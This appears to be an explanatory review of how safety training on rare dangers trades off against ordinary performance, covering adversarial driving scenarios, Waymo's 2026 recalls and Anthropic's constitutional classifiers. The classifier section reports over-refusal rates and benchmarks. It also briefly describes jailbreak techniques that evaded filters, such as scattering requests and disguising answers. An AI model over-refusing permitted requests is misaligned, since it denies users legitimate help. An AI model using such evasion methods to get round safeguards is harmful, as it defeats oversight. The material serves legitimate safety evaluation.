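Such a poor driver is far from the trade-off curve, so its ordinary and rare-case performance can improve together. The results disprove the claim that training on dangerous events always harms ordinary driving. They don't test the argument of Tsipras and colleagues, which concerns a system that already performs well on ordinary cases by using every available cue. A car that crashes once in a million miles might have to give up some ordinary performance to handle rare events better.

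The small amount of training data could also explain much of the gain. The 382 training scenes contain only about 51 minutes of driving. Training lasts up to a million steps, or 28 hours of driving, so the replay-only car went through each scene more than 30 times. AlignADV's car trained on the same scenes with up to five stored variants of each. The benefit may shrink with more recorded traffic, as it did with images in the experiments of Tsipras and colleagues. Mei and colleagues didn't train a car on several thousand recorded scenes for comparison, so their results don't show whether AlignADV's car learned from the danger or merely from the variety.

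The test set is also small, with only 98 scenes. The fall from 18.65% to 11.80% amounts to about seven fewer crashes, and CAT's advantage over replay amounts to fewer than three. A crash rate of 11.8% in 98 independent scenes is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 7% to 20%. Comparisons between the cars are somewhat more reliable than this range suggests, because they all drove the same scenes.

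Log replay also reproduces ordinary traffic imperfectly. Recorded vehicles don't react to the ego vehicle, so if it brakes earlier than the original driver did, the vehicle behind may run into it. On a real road, the driver behind would probably have slowed down. Some of the "ordinary" crashes may therefore be caused by the simulation, and the test may penalize caution more than real traffic would.

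### Where the caution shows up

A slightly older study, *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation Through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (Nie, Mei and colleagues, 2025), did measure speed. It used the same simulator and dataset to test a generator called SAGE.

SAGE lets researchers adjust how aggressive the generated traffic is. They train two versions of a traffic generator, one leaning towards aggressive behaviour and the other towards realistic behaviour, then average their parameters with a weight λ on the aggressive version. If a parameter is 0.8 in the realistic version and 1.2 in the aggressive one, a λ of 0.25 makes it 0.9. While training the car, they gradually raise both λ and the share of runs with a generated attack. The gradual increase is meant to prevent the car from adapting to attacks so much that it fails in normal driving.

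SAGE also treats a path as invalid if it runs off the road or through a stationary car, whereas other methods may only give it a lower score. Without that rule, the generator learned to take off-road shortcuts.

The table compares four cars. Speed and completion come from SAGE's most aggressive scenarios.

| Training | Speed relative to replay | Completion | Collisions, SAGE scenarios | Collisions, CAT scenarios | Collisions, rule-based scenarios |
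|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only (replay) | — | 62% | 44% | 45.4% | 46.1% |
| Rule-based attacks | 32% slower | 50% | 33% | 34.8% | 29.3% |
| CAT | 22% slower | 58% | 37% | 29.8% | 38.9% |
| SAGE | 2% faster | 69% | 31% | 30.7% | 33.4% |

Cars trained on harsher attacks drove more slowly. When the ego vehicle repeated its recorded path, the rule-based attacks hit it every time, CAT's 95% of the time and SAGE's 76%. The cars trained on rule-based attacks and CAT crashed less than the car trained only on replay, but covered less of their routes. The car trained on SAGE's weaker attacks was faster and safer than the replay-only car. How often a generator causes collisions is therefore a poor guide to its value in training.

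These speeds come from dangerous traffic, where slowing down may be sensible, so they don't prove that the cars would drive needlessly slowly on an ordinary street. Nie and colleagues report that the SAGE-trained car performed best overall in log replay. They credit the gradual schedule with reducing catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills while learning new ones.

The evidence against CAT is inconsistent. In SAGE's scenarios, the CAT-trained car completed 58% of its route and the replay-only car 62%. In CAT's own scenarios, both completed about 66%. In Mei and colleagues' adversarial traffic, the CAT-trained car completed 67.7% and the replay-only car 65.8%. All three results come from studies led by the same two researchers, using one simulator and one dataset. CAT may make a car needlessly cautious under some training and test conditions, but these studies don't establish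 that it usually does.

Both studies also promote a rival to CAT. Researchers spend more effort tuning their own method than a competitor's, so the inventors of CAT might have got better results from it.

### Near misses and the seesaw problem

In Nie and colleagues' experiment, one car was trained on rule-based attacks and another on attacks generated by CAT. Each had the fewest collisions against the kind of attack it was trained on but did noticeably worse against the other kind, so part of what it learned was specific to its training attacks.

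Henry Liu, who wrote about the "curse of rarity" with Feng, describes a similar pattern, which he calls the seesaw problem, in University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* (2026). Engineers find a weakness and train the car on simulated variations of it, but later another side of the same problem appears, or an entirely new problem. The new failure may occur in ordinary traffic or in another rare event, so a developer who retests only the fixed weakness will miss it.

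Liu's team and researchers at Tsinghua University published a remedy in *Nature Communications* in 2026. They had released the code in July 2024 as *Software for "Breaking through safety performance stagnation in autonomous vehicles with dense learning"*. According to *Self-driving cars*, a summary from the University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute (UMTRI), the method generates valuable training situations in simulation and prioritizes them over routine driving data. Liu says that developers instinctively include many crashes, but that training works better with both crashes and near misses. In simulated tests, near misses happen a thousand times as often as crashes.

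Suppose a car cuts in twice in the same way. The ego vehicle brakes after 0.9 seconds the first time and hits it, then brakes after 0.4 seconds the second time and stops just short. The crash alone shows that 0.9 seconds was too late, but not what would have worked. The near miss shows that 0.4 seconds was soon enough, which also proves that the scenario was resolvable. This test of resolvability is stricter than AlignADV's because the driver avoided the crash without knowing the future.

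The team reports a 90% improvement in safety performance at Mcity, the university's test track. None of the other training studies reports a result from a physical test site. But the university's account doesn't define "safety performance", describe the car used for comparison or give the number of test runs. Without the underlying counts, it's hard to judge the strength of the evidence. A fall from 1,000 crashes to 100 would be far more convincing than a fall from ten to one, though both are 90% improvements.

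The announcement also gives no results for ordinary driving. Mei and colleagues cite the study as evidence that training on unsolvable scenarios severely reduces route completion and efficiency in normal traffic. Their own results for CAT suggest the opposite, since the CAT car completed more of its route in ordinary traffic than the replay-only car did. Impossible scenarios may do more harm to a car that already drives well than to one that crashes every 43 seconds.

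### Letting an expert take over

An expert can also provide the good response that a dangerous run needs to contain. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a training system called SAGE-RL, which is unrelated to SAGE. When the estimated risk rises during training, an expert temporarily takes control. The car learns from the expert's actions, and the researchers report that it then handles similar hazards better on its own.

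They tested this in CARLA, another driving simulator, with a pedestrian who steps out from behind an obstacle that blocks the car's lidar. The car had never encountered such an event in training, and trying random actions often led to an immediate collision. The researchers also observed temporary gains in reward alongside repeated safety violations, so a rising training score doesn't by itself mean that a car is becoming safer.

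A hidden pedestrian, like a drift that may become a cut-in, can force a real loss in ordinary performance, because a parked van with a child behind it looks the same as one without. Suppose the child steps out 15 metres ahead of a car that takes half a second to react and then brakes at 8 metres per second squared. The car needs 19 metres to stop from 50 km/h, so it hits the child, but it needs only 13 metres from 40 km/h. To avoid every such collision, the car has to slow down for every parked van, which adds 1.8 seconds for each 100 metres it drives at 40 km/h instead of 50.

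An expert who slows down for every van may be teaching good driving or needless caution, depending on how often children step out from behind vans. To measure how much this training slows the car, a tester has to time the trained car as it passes vans with nobody behind them.

### Fog and other changes in what the car sees

The cars in the AlignADV experiments received the positions and speeds of other vehicles directly from the simulator, so the experiments did not test whether training a camera system in simulated fog or snow makes it worse at recognising things in clear weather.

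Developers can add fog to a clear photograph with a standard formula from atmospheric optics:

foggy brightness = t × clear brightness + (1 − t) × fog brightness, with t = exp(−βd),

where d is the distance to the object and β is the density of the fog. Suppose a pedestrian's coat differs from the road behind it by 40 brightness levels. In fog with a visibility of about 100 metres, β is 0.03 per metre. At a distance of 50 metres, t is 0.22, and the difference shrinks to 9 levels.

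A detector that learns to classify any faint shape with a contrast of 9 levels as a pedestrian will raise false alarms over shadows on a clear day. But fog is visible across the whole picture, so the detector can learn to apply that rule only when distant objects look washed out. Every generated foggy photograph has a clear original with the same labels, so the developer can train on both and test the detector on clear photographs it hasn't seen.

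In the driving experiment by Lechner and colleagues, most of the normally trained networks coped with both summer and winter roads, which gives some reason for optimism.

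## What language-model safeguards cost ordinary users

The driving studies tested weak cars in a simulator, where ordinary traffic was replayed from old recordings. Developers of language models can measure ordinary performance more directly, by running a safety filter on real conversations and counting how many it blocks. The rare event in this case is a request for serious help with a weapon, and the filter's main harm to ordinary performance is over-refusal, or blocking harmless requests.

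The best-documented filters come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two of them. One reads the user's request, and the other reads Claude's answer as Claude writes it and can stop it partway. They are meant to block jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safety training. The team worried most about universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a field, because someone without expertise would need reliable help with many steps to make a weapon.

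### From written rules to a trained filter

The developer builds the filter in five steps:

1. Write a "constitution", a list of prohibited and permitted topics in plain language. For chemical weapons, the prohibited topics include purifying restricted chemicals, and the permitted ones include common medicines and school chemistry.
2. Have a language model without safety training write requests on every topic, along with harmful and harmless answers. Remove any refusals that slip in.
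3. Multiply the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and applying known jailbreak techniques.
4. Train the filter on both kinds of example, plus a pool of harmless conversations.
5. Choose the score above which the filter blocks a conversation.

In the last step, Sharma and colleagues looked for the thresholds that caught the most attacks without exceeding fixed limits on false alarms. One limit let the filters add at most half a percentage point of refusals on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. Because a low refusal rate is partly the researchers' choice, a filter is better judged by how many attacks it catches at that rate.

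### Why the filter needs harmless near neighbours

If the word "purify" appears in 400 of 1,000 harmful training requests and in none of the harmless ones, the filter can treat the word as proof of bad intent and block a student who asks how to purify water. Adding 400 harmless requests about purifying water or natural gas makes the word useless as evidence, so the filter has to learn what the user wants to purify.

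Anthropic's list of permitted topics deliberately includes some that echo the wording of the prohibited ones, such as purifying natural gas, scaling up agriculture and getting access to a college laboratory. It also includes crimes unrelated to chemistry, such as making a fake ID, because the filter is meant only to stop chemical weapons.

Sharma and colleagues found that adding examples from this list to the training data improved their filters' robustness by more than 40%. Harmless examples help catch attacks because a filter that gives high scores to innocent chemistry questions needs a high threshold to stay within its limit on false alarms, and more attacks then score below it. Removing any one of the three groups (harmless chemistry, harmless requests on other subjects, and harmful requests on other subjects) also made the filters worse.

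The team left out the "benign" examples that its automated attack generator produced because they resembled prohibited content too closely for their labels to be reliable. Starting from a model with general safety training also hurt performance, probably because it already flags every mention of explosives as suspicious.

### The 2025 results came from two different filters

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype by inviting 405 people, of whom about 183 were active, to find a universal jailbreak for ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They offered up to $15,000 per report. They estimated that participants spent 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. None of the 113 reports contained a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

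The prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude's website, which made it unusable as a product. The team then built an improved version that covered only chemical weapons and tested it with computer-generated attacks, including kinds it had not seen in training. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 86% to under 5%. On 5,000 real conversations, the filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. They also increased the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

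The thousands of hours of human attacks therefore tested a different filter from the one that produced the 0.38%. The 0.38 points represent only 19 conversations, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6 points. The figure also covers only chemical weapons. When the team applied the improved method to the prototype's broader rules, the resulting filter refused about 1.74% of traffic.

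Safeguards affect chemists much more than other users. In 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat, Claude itself refused 3.6%, and the filters blocked another 3.4%. The filters wrongly flagged 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, compared with 1.5% of those in MMLU, a broader and easier exam.

### The 2026 successor

Further testing showed that attackers could get past the first-generation classifiers by scattering a request across harmless-looking text, or by getting the model to disguise its answer so that a filter reading only the answer would not detect the harmful content. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, fixed much of this with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the request but needed 50% more compute than the first generation.

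A full classifier takes much more computation than a linear probe, so the system runs the probe first. While Claude writes, the probe computes a weighted sum of the model's internal activations, the numbers the model has already calculated to produce its next word. The probe passes suspicious conversations to the classifier, and the system then combines the two scores. The probe can raise many false alarms because it doesn't block anything by itself. It sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier. The combined score also catches more attacks than either score alone, since the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

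Training the probe raises its own near-neighbour problem. Two conversations can share an innocent opening, with only one of them turning harmful later. If the label covers the whole conversation, ordinary training pushes the score for the opening towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight each position t by

wₜ = exp(zₜ/τ) / Σ exp(zₛ/τ),

where zₜ is the probe's score at t, averaged over the 16 most recent tokens (words or parts of words), τ is a constant, which they set to 1, and the sum covers every position s. Suppose a harmful conversation has three positions with scores of −4, −4 and 4. The last gets 99.9% of the weight, so training hardly penalises the probe for calling the opening harmless. In an innocent conversation, a single confident alarm would get nearly all the weight, and training would penalise it heavily.

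The table compares four systems. A serious weakness is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight test questions, each with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer.

| System | Filter cost relative to first generation | Serious weaknesses found | Attack attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
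| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

If the first generation added about 24% to the cost of running the model, as in the 2025 paper, the newest system would add less than 1%.

Refusals fell by less than the paper's headline comparison suggests. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05%, measured on a month of traffic from December 2025, with the 0.38% from 2025. Their own version of the first-generation system had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so the like-for-like reduction is about a third. The two intermediate systems refused less often than the final one.

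The evidence that the newer systems protect better is suggestive. At the first generation's rate, attackers would have found about 3.7 serious weaknesses on average in 198,000 attempts, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. Across the three newer systems, attackers found 8 in 993,000 attempts, which is more convincing, but Anthropic changed some of the questions and rewards between tests. Experts outside the bounty programme also used automated tools and a lot of effort to find universal jailbreaks for the system with two classifiers in sequence.

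### What lowered the refusals

These results mostly support the view that the loss comes from limited data and poor training. Under the same rules, the improved 2025 method cut refusals from 44% to 1.74% of traffic, and fewer attacks succeeded in a sample from the human test. Raising the threshold alone would also have reduced refusals, but it would have let more attacks through. The sampled attacks had been designed for the prototype, however, which made the test easier for the improved version. The team added harmless topics, training data and more ways of altering examples together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. In separate experiments, filters generally caught more attacks at the same rate of false alarms when they were larger or were trained on more data or more kinds of alteration.

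Some loss will probably remain, because a toxicologist and a poisoner can type exactly the same question, and a filter that has only the text must treat them alike. A classifier likewise can't separate a cancer from a cyst that looks identical on the scan. At least part of the 26% in the GPQA result was avoidable, however, and came from the filter handling chemistry poorly, since larger filters generally flagged fewer harmless questions without catching fewer attacks.

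The clinical statisticians' objection to oversampling matters less here because the developer uses the filter's scores only to decide what to block, and sets the blocking threshold using realistic conversations.

### Why nearly all alarms can be false

Even an excellent filter raises mostly false alarms when harmful requests are very rare. Suppose 1 request in 100,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 95% of harmful requests and flags 0.1% of harmless ones. In 10 million requests, it would do this:

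| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 95 | about 10,000 |
| Answered | 5 | about 9,989,900 |
| Total | 100 | 9,999,900 |

The filter raises about 105 false alarms for each true detection. But on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, 99.9% of its alarms would be correct.

Catching every harmful request would only reduce the number of false alarms per detection from 105 to 100, whereas halving the false-alarm rate would halve it. At 0.05%, the rate at which the newest Anthropic system flagged traffic, it would be about 53. Whether that is acceptable depends on the harm. Annoying 53 users is justified to stop one serious attempt at making a nerve agent, but not to stop one rude joke.

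The 1 in 100,000 figure is invented, and the real one can't be inferred from Anthropic's flag rate. One persistent attacker can send thousands of requests. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, 20 attempts would give the attacker a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. At a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, an innocent user who sends 20 requests a day would trigger a false alarm about once every 100 days. At the 2025 filters' rate for chemistry conversations, a chemist would trigger one about every 29 conversations, in addition to Claude's own refusals.

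### How testers measure over-refusal

Even without a filter, the model itself can refuse harmless requests. Benchmarks test for this with requests that sound dangerous but aren't. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) gives the example of a player who asks how to kill someone in the video game *Call of Duty*. XSTest and OR-Bench, both from 2024, made this kind of test standard, and Sharma and colleagues used OR-Bench when setting their thresholds. A tester can count refusals by searching for stock phrases or by asking another language model to judge each answer, and the choice can change the score.

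Newer benchmarks cover longer conversations. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) includes a language lesson in which a model follows several instructions and then refuses a safe one. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) measures both over-refusal and harmful compliance, because a model that answers everything would get a perfect score if only over-refusal were measured.

Developers report their own results in system cards, the safety documents they publish with new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 places its over-refusal rate among the lowest of any recent model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra beats GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 on both safety for harmful requests and helpfulness for legitimate ones, which is consistent with a better trade-off between the two. By contrast, Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity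 requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 in coding tests, but also refused more harmless ones.

OpenAI deliberately chose difficult conversations and warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic, so these claims don't give the rate an ordinary user would experience. It also tested the model without the separate safeguards used in deployment, so a request that only a filter would block doesn't count as a refusal.

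An outside leaderboard, RefusalBench, gives much higher rates for some models:

| Model | Benign requests refused | Borderline requests refused | Dual-use requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3% | 54% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4% | 3% | 17% |
| GLM-5 | 0% | 0% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33% | 91% | 100% |

Claude Opus 4.6 is older than Opus 5, so its 33% doesn't refute Anthropic's claim about the newer model, but the figure does show how much a refusal rate depends on who chooses the requests. The leaderboard also counts refusing a dual-use request, one with both legitimate and harmful uses, as the right answer, though a researcher with a legitimate purpose might disagree.

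Outsiders can write their own test questions but can't see a company's private traffic, so only Anthropic can check how many of the conversations in its 0.05% came from chemists and how many from attackers. Even Anthropic can't count users who stopped asking after a refusal, or harmful requests that its filter missed and nobody reported.

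## Whether generated tests predict failures in the real world

Anthropic can check a safety filter against a month of real conversations, but recordings of real driving contain too few floods or wrong-way trucks to check a car's handling of them the same way. If a car passes 10,000 generated floods, its developer has learned how it handles the simulator's floods, but engineers disagree about how much that proves about real ones.

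### The case for simulation

A simulator lets an engineer change one thing at a time. She can send a car towards the same flooded road at ten speeds and ten water depths, and find where it starts to fail. On a real road, the light, the current and the grip of the tyres would also change between runs, so she couldn't be sure what had changed the result. She can also repeat all 100 simulated runs on the next version of the software.

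An engineer can use generated inputs to test a system in dangerous situations without putting anyone at risk. A track team can use a foam car to stage another vehicle cutting in, but it can't responsibly send people into deep moving water for a test.

Simulated traffic, unlike the traffic in log replay, can react when the vehicle under test brakes or swerves, so engineers can see how its evasive manoeuvre affects other road users. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls replay insufficient for this reason. If the traffic model also matches recorded driving, the results can support an estimate of the crash rate.

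Repeatability depends on someone maintaining the simulator. LG stopped developing its SVL driving simulator in 2022 and shut down the servers behind it. Researchers who later wanted to study about 1,000 crashes generated in SVL had to redraw them in two dimensions from positions saved every half second. In 122 cases, the drawings didn't show the vehicles touching.

### The case against

Extra runs reduce random error but don't correct mistakes in the simulator. If the simulator draws deep water as shiny asphalt and lets the car drive through unharmed, the car will pass all 10,000 runs, and the measured failure rate will look very precise but be wrong.

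The other objection is that engineers test only what they think of, or what their generator can produce. Even familiar hazards combine in more ways than anyone can test. Ten scene features with five settings each give almost 9.8 million combinations, and 100,000 different runs would cover about 1% of them. The Chinese industry column *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (具身研习社, 2026) makes this point about roadworks, where a car trained on cones, fast traffic and temporary signs may still fail when it meets a new arrangement of them.

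The hardest problem to detect is a blind spot that the simulator shares with the driving software. Suppose the software mishandles 10% of hazard types and the simulator misrepresents 10%. If these errors are independent, only 1% of hazard types will be both mishandled by the software and missed in simulation. But if engineers built both from the same recordings, the same gaps may cause both sets of errors, and up to 10% could be missed. A separate critic can reduce a related risk, but only where its mistakes differ from the driving software's. Waymo warns that without a good critic the driving software risks "grading its own homework", and it uses a separate AI system, the Waymo Critic, to look for bad driving on the road and in simulation.

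### Comparing generated crashes with recorded ones

One way to test whether generated crashes are realistic is to compare them with real ones. *Synthetic vs. Real*, by Song, Bensoussan and Mousavi, does this with two public collections. The real crashes came from reports that manufacturers must send to California's Department of Motor Vehicles. Of 603 reports, the researchers dropped 67 older ones that were hard to read and 254 in which a person was driving, which left 282. The 1,049 generated crashes came from DeepScenario, a collection made by searching for situations in which Apollo, an open-source driving system, would crash in the SVL simulator.

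They compared the five attributes they could extract from both collections. These are the main differences:

| Attribute | Value | Recorded crashes | Generated crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | Rain | 5.0% | 49.2% |
| Lighting | Dark, with street lights | 32.6% | 49.6% |
| Road surface | Wet | 6.0% | 49.2% |
| Road condition | Anything unusual | 3.2% | 0% |
| Collision type | Rear-end | 63.5% | 41.4% |
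| Collision type | Side-swipe | 17.4% | 34.6% |
| Collision type | With a pedestrian | 0.4% | 10.1% |

The difference in rain arises because DeepScenario used rain and sunshine equally often. If it rains during 5% of real driving, weighting the generated crashes to match lowers the share in rain to about 5%. The high share of pedestrian crashes isn't necessarily a fault, since a search for rare events is supposed to find them more often than they occur in real driving.

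The near-equal split between wet and dry crashes is more worrying. If half the runs were in rain and so were half the crashes, rain made almost no difference to the simulated car. Darkness made almost none either. Apollo may cope equally well in all conditions, or the search may have been good enough to find crashes in any weather. Song and colleagues raise another possibility, that the simulator didn't reproduce the effect of poor light on the car's sensors. DeepScenario's lead author told them that SVL differed noticeably from reality, including in its weather, which changed instantly instead of gradually. The simulator could also throw a vehicle into the air after a collision.

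Weighting cannot make up for missing road conditions. Two of the recorded crashes happened in construction zones, but DeepScenario generated no crashes in them because SVL couldn't simulate construction zones. Neither collection contains a crash on a flooded road, although California's form has a box for flooding. An engineer who copied the recorded frequencies would therefore have generated no floods, even though a hazard that never appears in 282 independent crashes could still account for up to 1.1% of crashes, at 95% confidence.

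The researchers also measured how far each generated crash was from the nearest recorded one. They encoded each crash's five attributes as a row of 32 zeros and ones, compressed the row to six numbers, and calculated the straight-line distance. Removing repeats left 24 generated crashes and 40 recorded ones. On average, a generated crash was 0.17 from the nearest recorded one, while a recorded crash was 0.68 from the nearest other recorded one. Seventeen of the 24 generated crashes exactly matched a recorded one. Song and colleagues concluded that the generated crashes were similar to real ones, even though their frequencies were very different.

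That conclusion is too generous because the categories are so broad. DeepScenario had two kinds of weather, two kinds of lighting and six types of collision, and its search had filled all 24 combinations. Two crashes counted as identical could also involve different speeds, road layouts and mistakes, since the comparison included none of these. Song and colleagues recommend adding the vehicles' movements and relative positions.

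The distance measure also can't show whether the most interesting cases, those absent from the recorded data, could happen on real roads. DeepScenario produced six new combinations of weather, lighting and collision type, three of them involving pedestrians. These combinations may be real dangers that haven't yet harmed anyone in California, or they may be products of the simulator.

### Running the same test in both worlds

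Repeating a simulated test with a physical car gives more direct evidence. The obvious way to score the comparison is the agreement rate, or how often the two tests give the same result. But when failures are uncommon, a high agreement rate can hide a poor simulator. In this invented example, a team runs 200 tests in simulation and again on a track:

| | Fails on the track | Passes on the track |
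|---|---|---|
| Fails in simulation | 12 | 8 |
| Passes in simulation | 9 | 171 |

The simulator and track results agreed in 183 of 200 tests (91.5%), but the simulator missed 9 of the 21 failures on the track. A simulator that passed the car every time would have agreed with the track in 89.5% of tests.

The team therefore needs to know what share of simulated failures are real (here 60%) and what share of simulated passes are false (5%). To measure the second, it has to repeat on the track some of the tests that the car passed in simulation. Track time is expensive, so the team may want to repeat only the 20 simulated failures, but that would reveal the eight false alarms and none of the nine missed failures, which matter more for safety.

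Engineers can also compare measurements instead of pass/fail results. Song and colleagues describe a method by Reisgys and colleagues in which engineers accept a simulation if its error, compared with proving-ground tests, stays within a set tolerance. Suppose a simulated car stops from 40 miles per hour in 20 metres and the real one needs 22. The error is about 9%, so engineers would accept the simulation if the tolerance were 10%. But if the simulated car stopped one metre short of a pedestrian, the real car would hit him, so a simulated stop should count as a pass only if it leaves more than two metres to spare.

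Generated tests that match real-world results for braking may not match them for anything else. For example, Feng and colleagues tested a real car's brakes and steering on a test track among simulated traffic, but didn't test its sensors.

### Waymo's flooded roads and closed lanes

Waymo's experience in 2026 may offer a test of the argument. The company's February demonstrations of the Waymo World Model included a flooded cul-de-sac. Waymo said that simulating such "impossible" events prepared its cars long before they met them in the real world.

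On 20 April, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio reached a flooded road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down but kept driving. The flood swept it into a creek (Texas Public Radio, *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio*, 2026). Earlier that month, flood water had stranded another empty Waymo car in the city. Nobody was hurt in either incident.

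Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because their software might slow down for a flooded lane on a faster road but not stop. (The NHTSA report is dated 6 May, but *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) gives the filing date as 30 April.) No cars had to go to a garage. On the day of the accident, Waymo changed its maps and weather rules to keep the fleet off faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. It was still developing a final remedy when it filed the report, and NHTSA told it to describe that remedy in an amended filing.

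A second recall, in June, covered 3,871 vehicles that could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), first filed on 17 June, Waymo described six events in Phoenix in April in which its cars drove past signs for closed ramps. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane.

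The construction problem occurred because the software sometimes didn't recognise the construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo began installing new software on 16 June to address both faults and to slow the car when it detects that it may be in a construction zone. All its driverless vehicles had the update by 29 June, according to NHTSA's revised report of 2 July.

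Both responses restricted ordinary service. Waymo suspended rides in San Antonio, its longest pause there, and expected to resume them in the week of 13 May. It restricted freeway driving on 19 May and began to lift the restriction on 25 June, 37 days later. The flood measures also prevented some trips elsewhere when Waymo judged the risk too high, even if the road turned out to be dry.

Floods disrupted the service again in November. Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that several cars had caused traffic jams during a storm because they couldn't get through flooded streets. Getting stuck in front of water is much better than driving into a creek, but it still blocks the road. We can't tell from the traffic jams alone whether the changes made after April contributed to them.

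The NHTSA recall reports don't mention simulation, so they don't show which simulations Waymo ran or whether they failed. Waymo may never have simulated deep water on a 40 mph road, which is quite different from a flooded cul-de-sac. It may have done so with water that behaved unrealistically. Or the simulation may have been accurate and the pass mark wrong. The San Antonio car detected the water and slowed down, so it would have passed a test that required only that. Better images of floods would help if the simulated water was unrealistic, but not if the pass mark was wrong.

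The recalls show that Waymo's checks as a whole, whatever they included, let these failures reach public roads. The company's low injury rate doesn't prove that its simulations work, since better sensors, cautious routes and experience on the road could also explain it.

### What regulators ask of simulation evidence

Regulators increasingly accept simulation as evidence, but they want manufacturers to justify trusting it. Song and colleagues note that the European Union's approval rules require manufacturers to evaluate any simulator they use, and to test against reasonably foreseeable dangers as well as recorded ones.

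The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, which hosts talks on vehicle standards, adopted worldwide rules for automated driving on 24 June 2026. The rules exist in two versions because countries belong to two separate vehicle treaties. One version is Global Technical Regulation No. 26. According to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), Canada is expected to update its own standards in the coming years. The other version is UN Regulation No. 185. According to a United Nations notice (2026), the treaty's members have six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do. The UN received the text on 28 July, so the regulation cannot take effect before late January 2027.

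Neither version works like a driving test with a fixed list of manoeuvres. As GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* records, the drafters relied more on three other things:

- **A safety management system**, the company's procedures for finding and controlling risks.
- **A safety case**, a documented argument that the vehicle is safe enough, with the evidence for it.
- **Monitoring in service**, with reports to the authorities after the vehicles are on the road.

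Manufacturers can use simulation results in the safety case only if they can show that the simulator is credible. UN News (2026) reports that test environments, including virtual ones, must meet "strict credibility criteria". Whether a simulator is credible depends on what the manufacturer is trying to prove. For example, one that reproduces braking on dry roads may provide good evidence about rear-end crashes but no useful evidence about floods.

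A June 2026 proposal to amend the global regulation, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. The authorities can also run their own tests to check the safety case. Under a proposed explanation of the UN regulation, also on GlobalAutoRegs, these tests may be virtual but should stay within what the tools can do. On that reading, an assessor couldn't confirm a claim about floods with a simulator that represents water badly.

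These requirements address unrealistic simulated sensors and physics better than they address overlooked hazards. A manufacturer can list the known limits of its simulator, but it can't list a hazard that neither its engineers nor the assessor has thought of. Monitoring cars in service is the main protection against such hazards, and it works only after cars have encountered them on public roads.

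Much of the detail was unsettled in late 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) describes draft advice on what evidence manufacturers should provide. The experts were due to review this advice in September. According to GlobalAutoRegs, separate talks on letting virtual tests replace physical ones across other vehicle regulations had not settled how to define levels of credibility or how to handle uncertainties and safety margins. Without an agreement, manufacturers and authorities have no common rule for how many metres of safety margin a simulated car must have.

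## Measuring the loss and limiting it

A developer can't stage enough real floods to check every synthetic one, but she has plenty of ordinary inputs to test whether an update has made the system worse at its everyday work. She can still easily miss the loss if it is small, affects only a few situations, or is offset in the average by improvements elsewhere.

### Fixing the test in advance

Before retraining the system, the developer should set aside an ordinary test set containing inputs at the frequencies the system meets in use. Nothing derived from this set should enter the training data. This rule is easy to break with generated traffic. If one test scene is used to generate 50 cut-ins for training, the retrained car will be tested on a scene whose variants it has already seen, which can inflate its score.

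Before she sees the results, she should also write down what counts as a failure, which subgroups she will examine and how large a loss she would accept. Otherwise she could choose definitions that make the update look good. For a car, she should record speed and route completion as well as crashes.

### Plotting the trade-off curve

Comparing one retrained system with the old one can show a loss in ordinary performance, but not whether a better compromise was available. To find out, the developer has to train several versions with different amounts or strengths of rare data and report each version's scores on rare and ordinary inputs. The best pairs of scores form the trade-off curve.

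Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, did this on CIFAR-10 with five pixel limits:

| Pixel limit in training | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy, attacks up to 2 | Accuracy, attacks up to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (normal training) | 95.1% | 8.9% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 93.1% | 76.8% | 20.5% |
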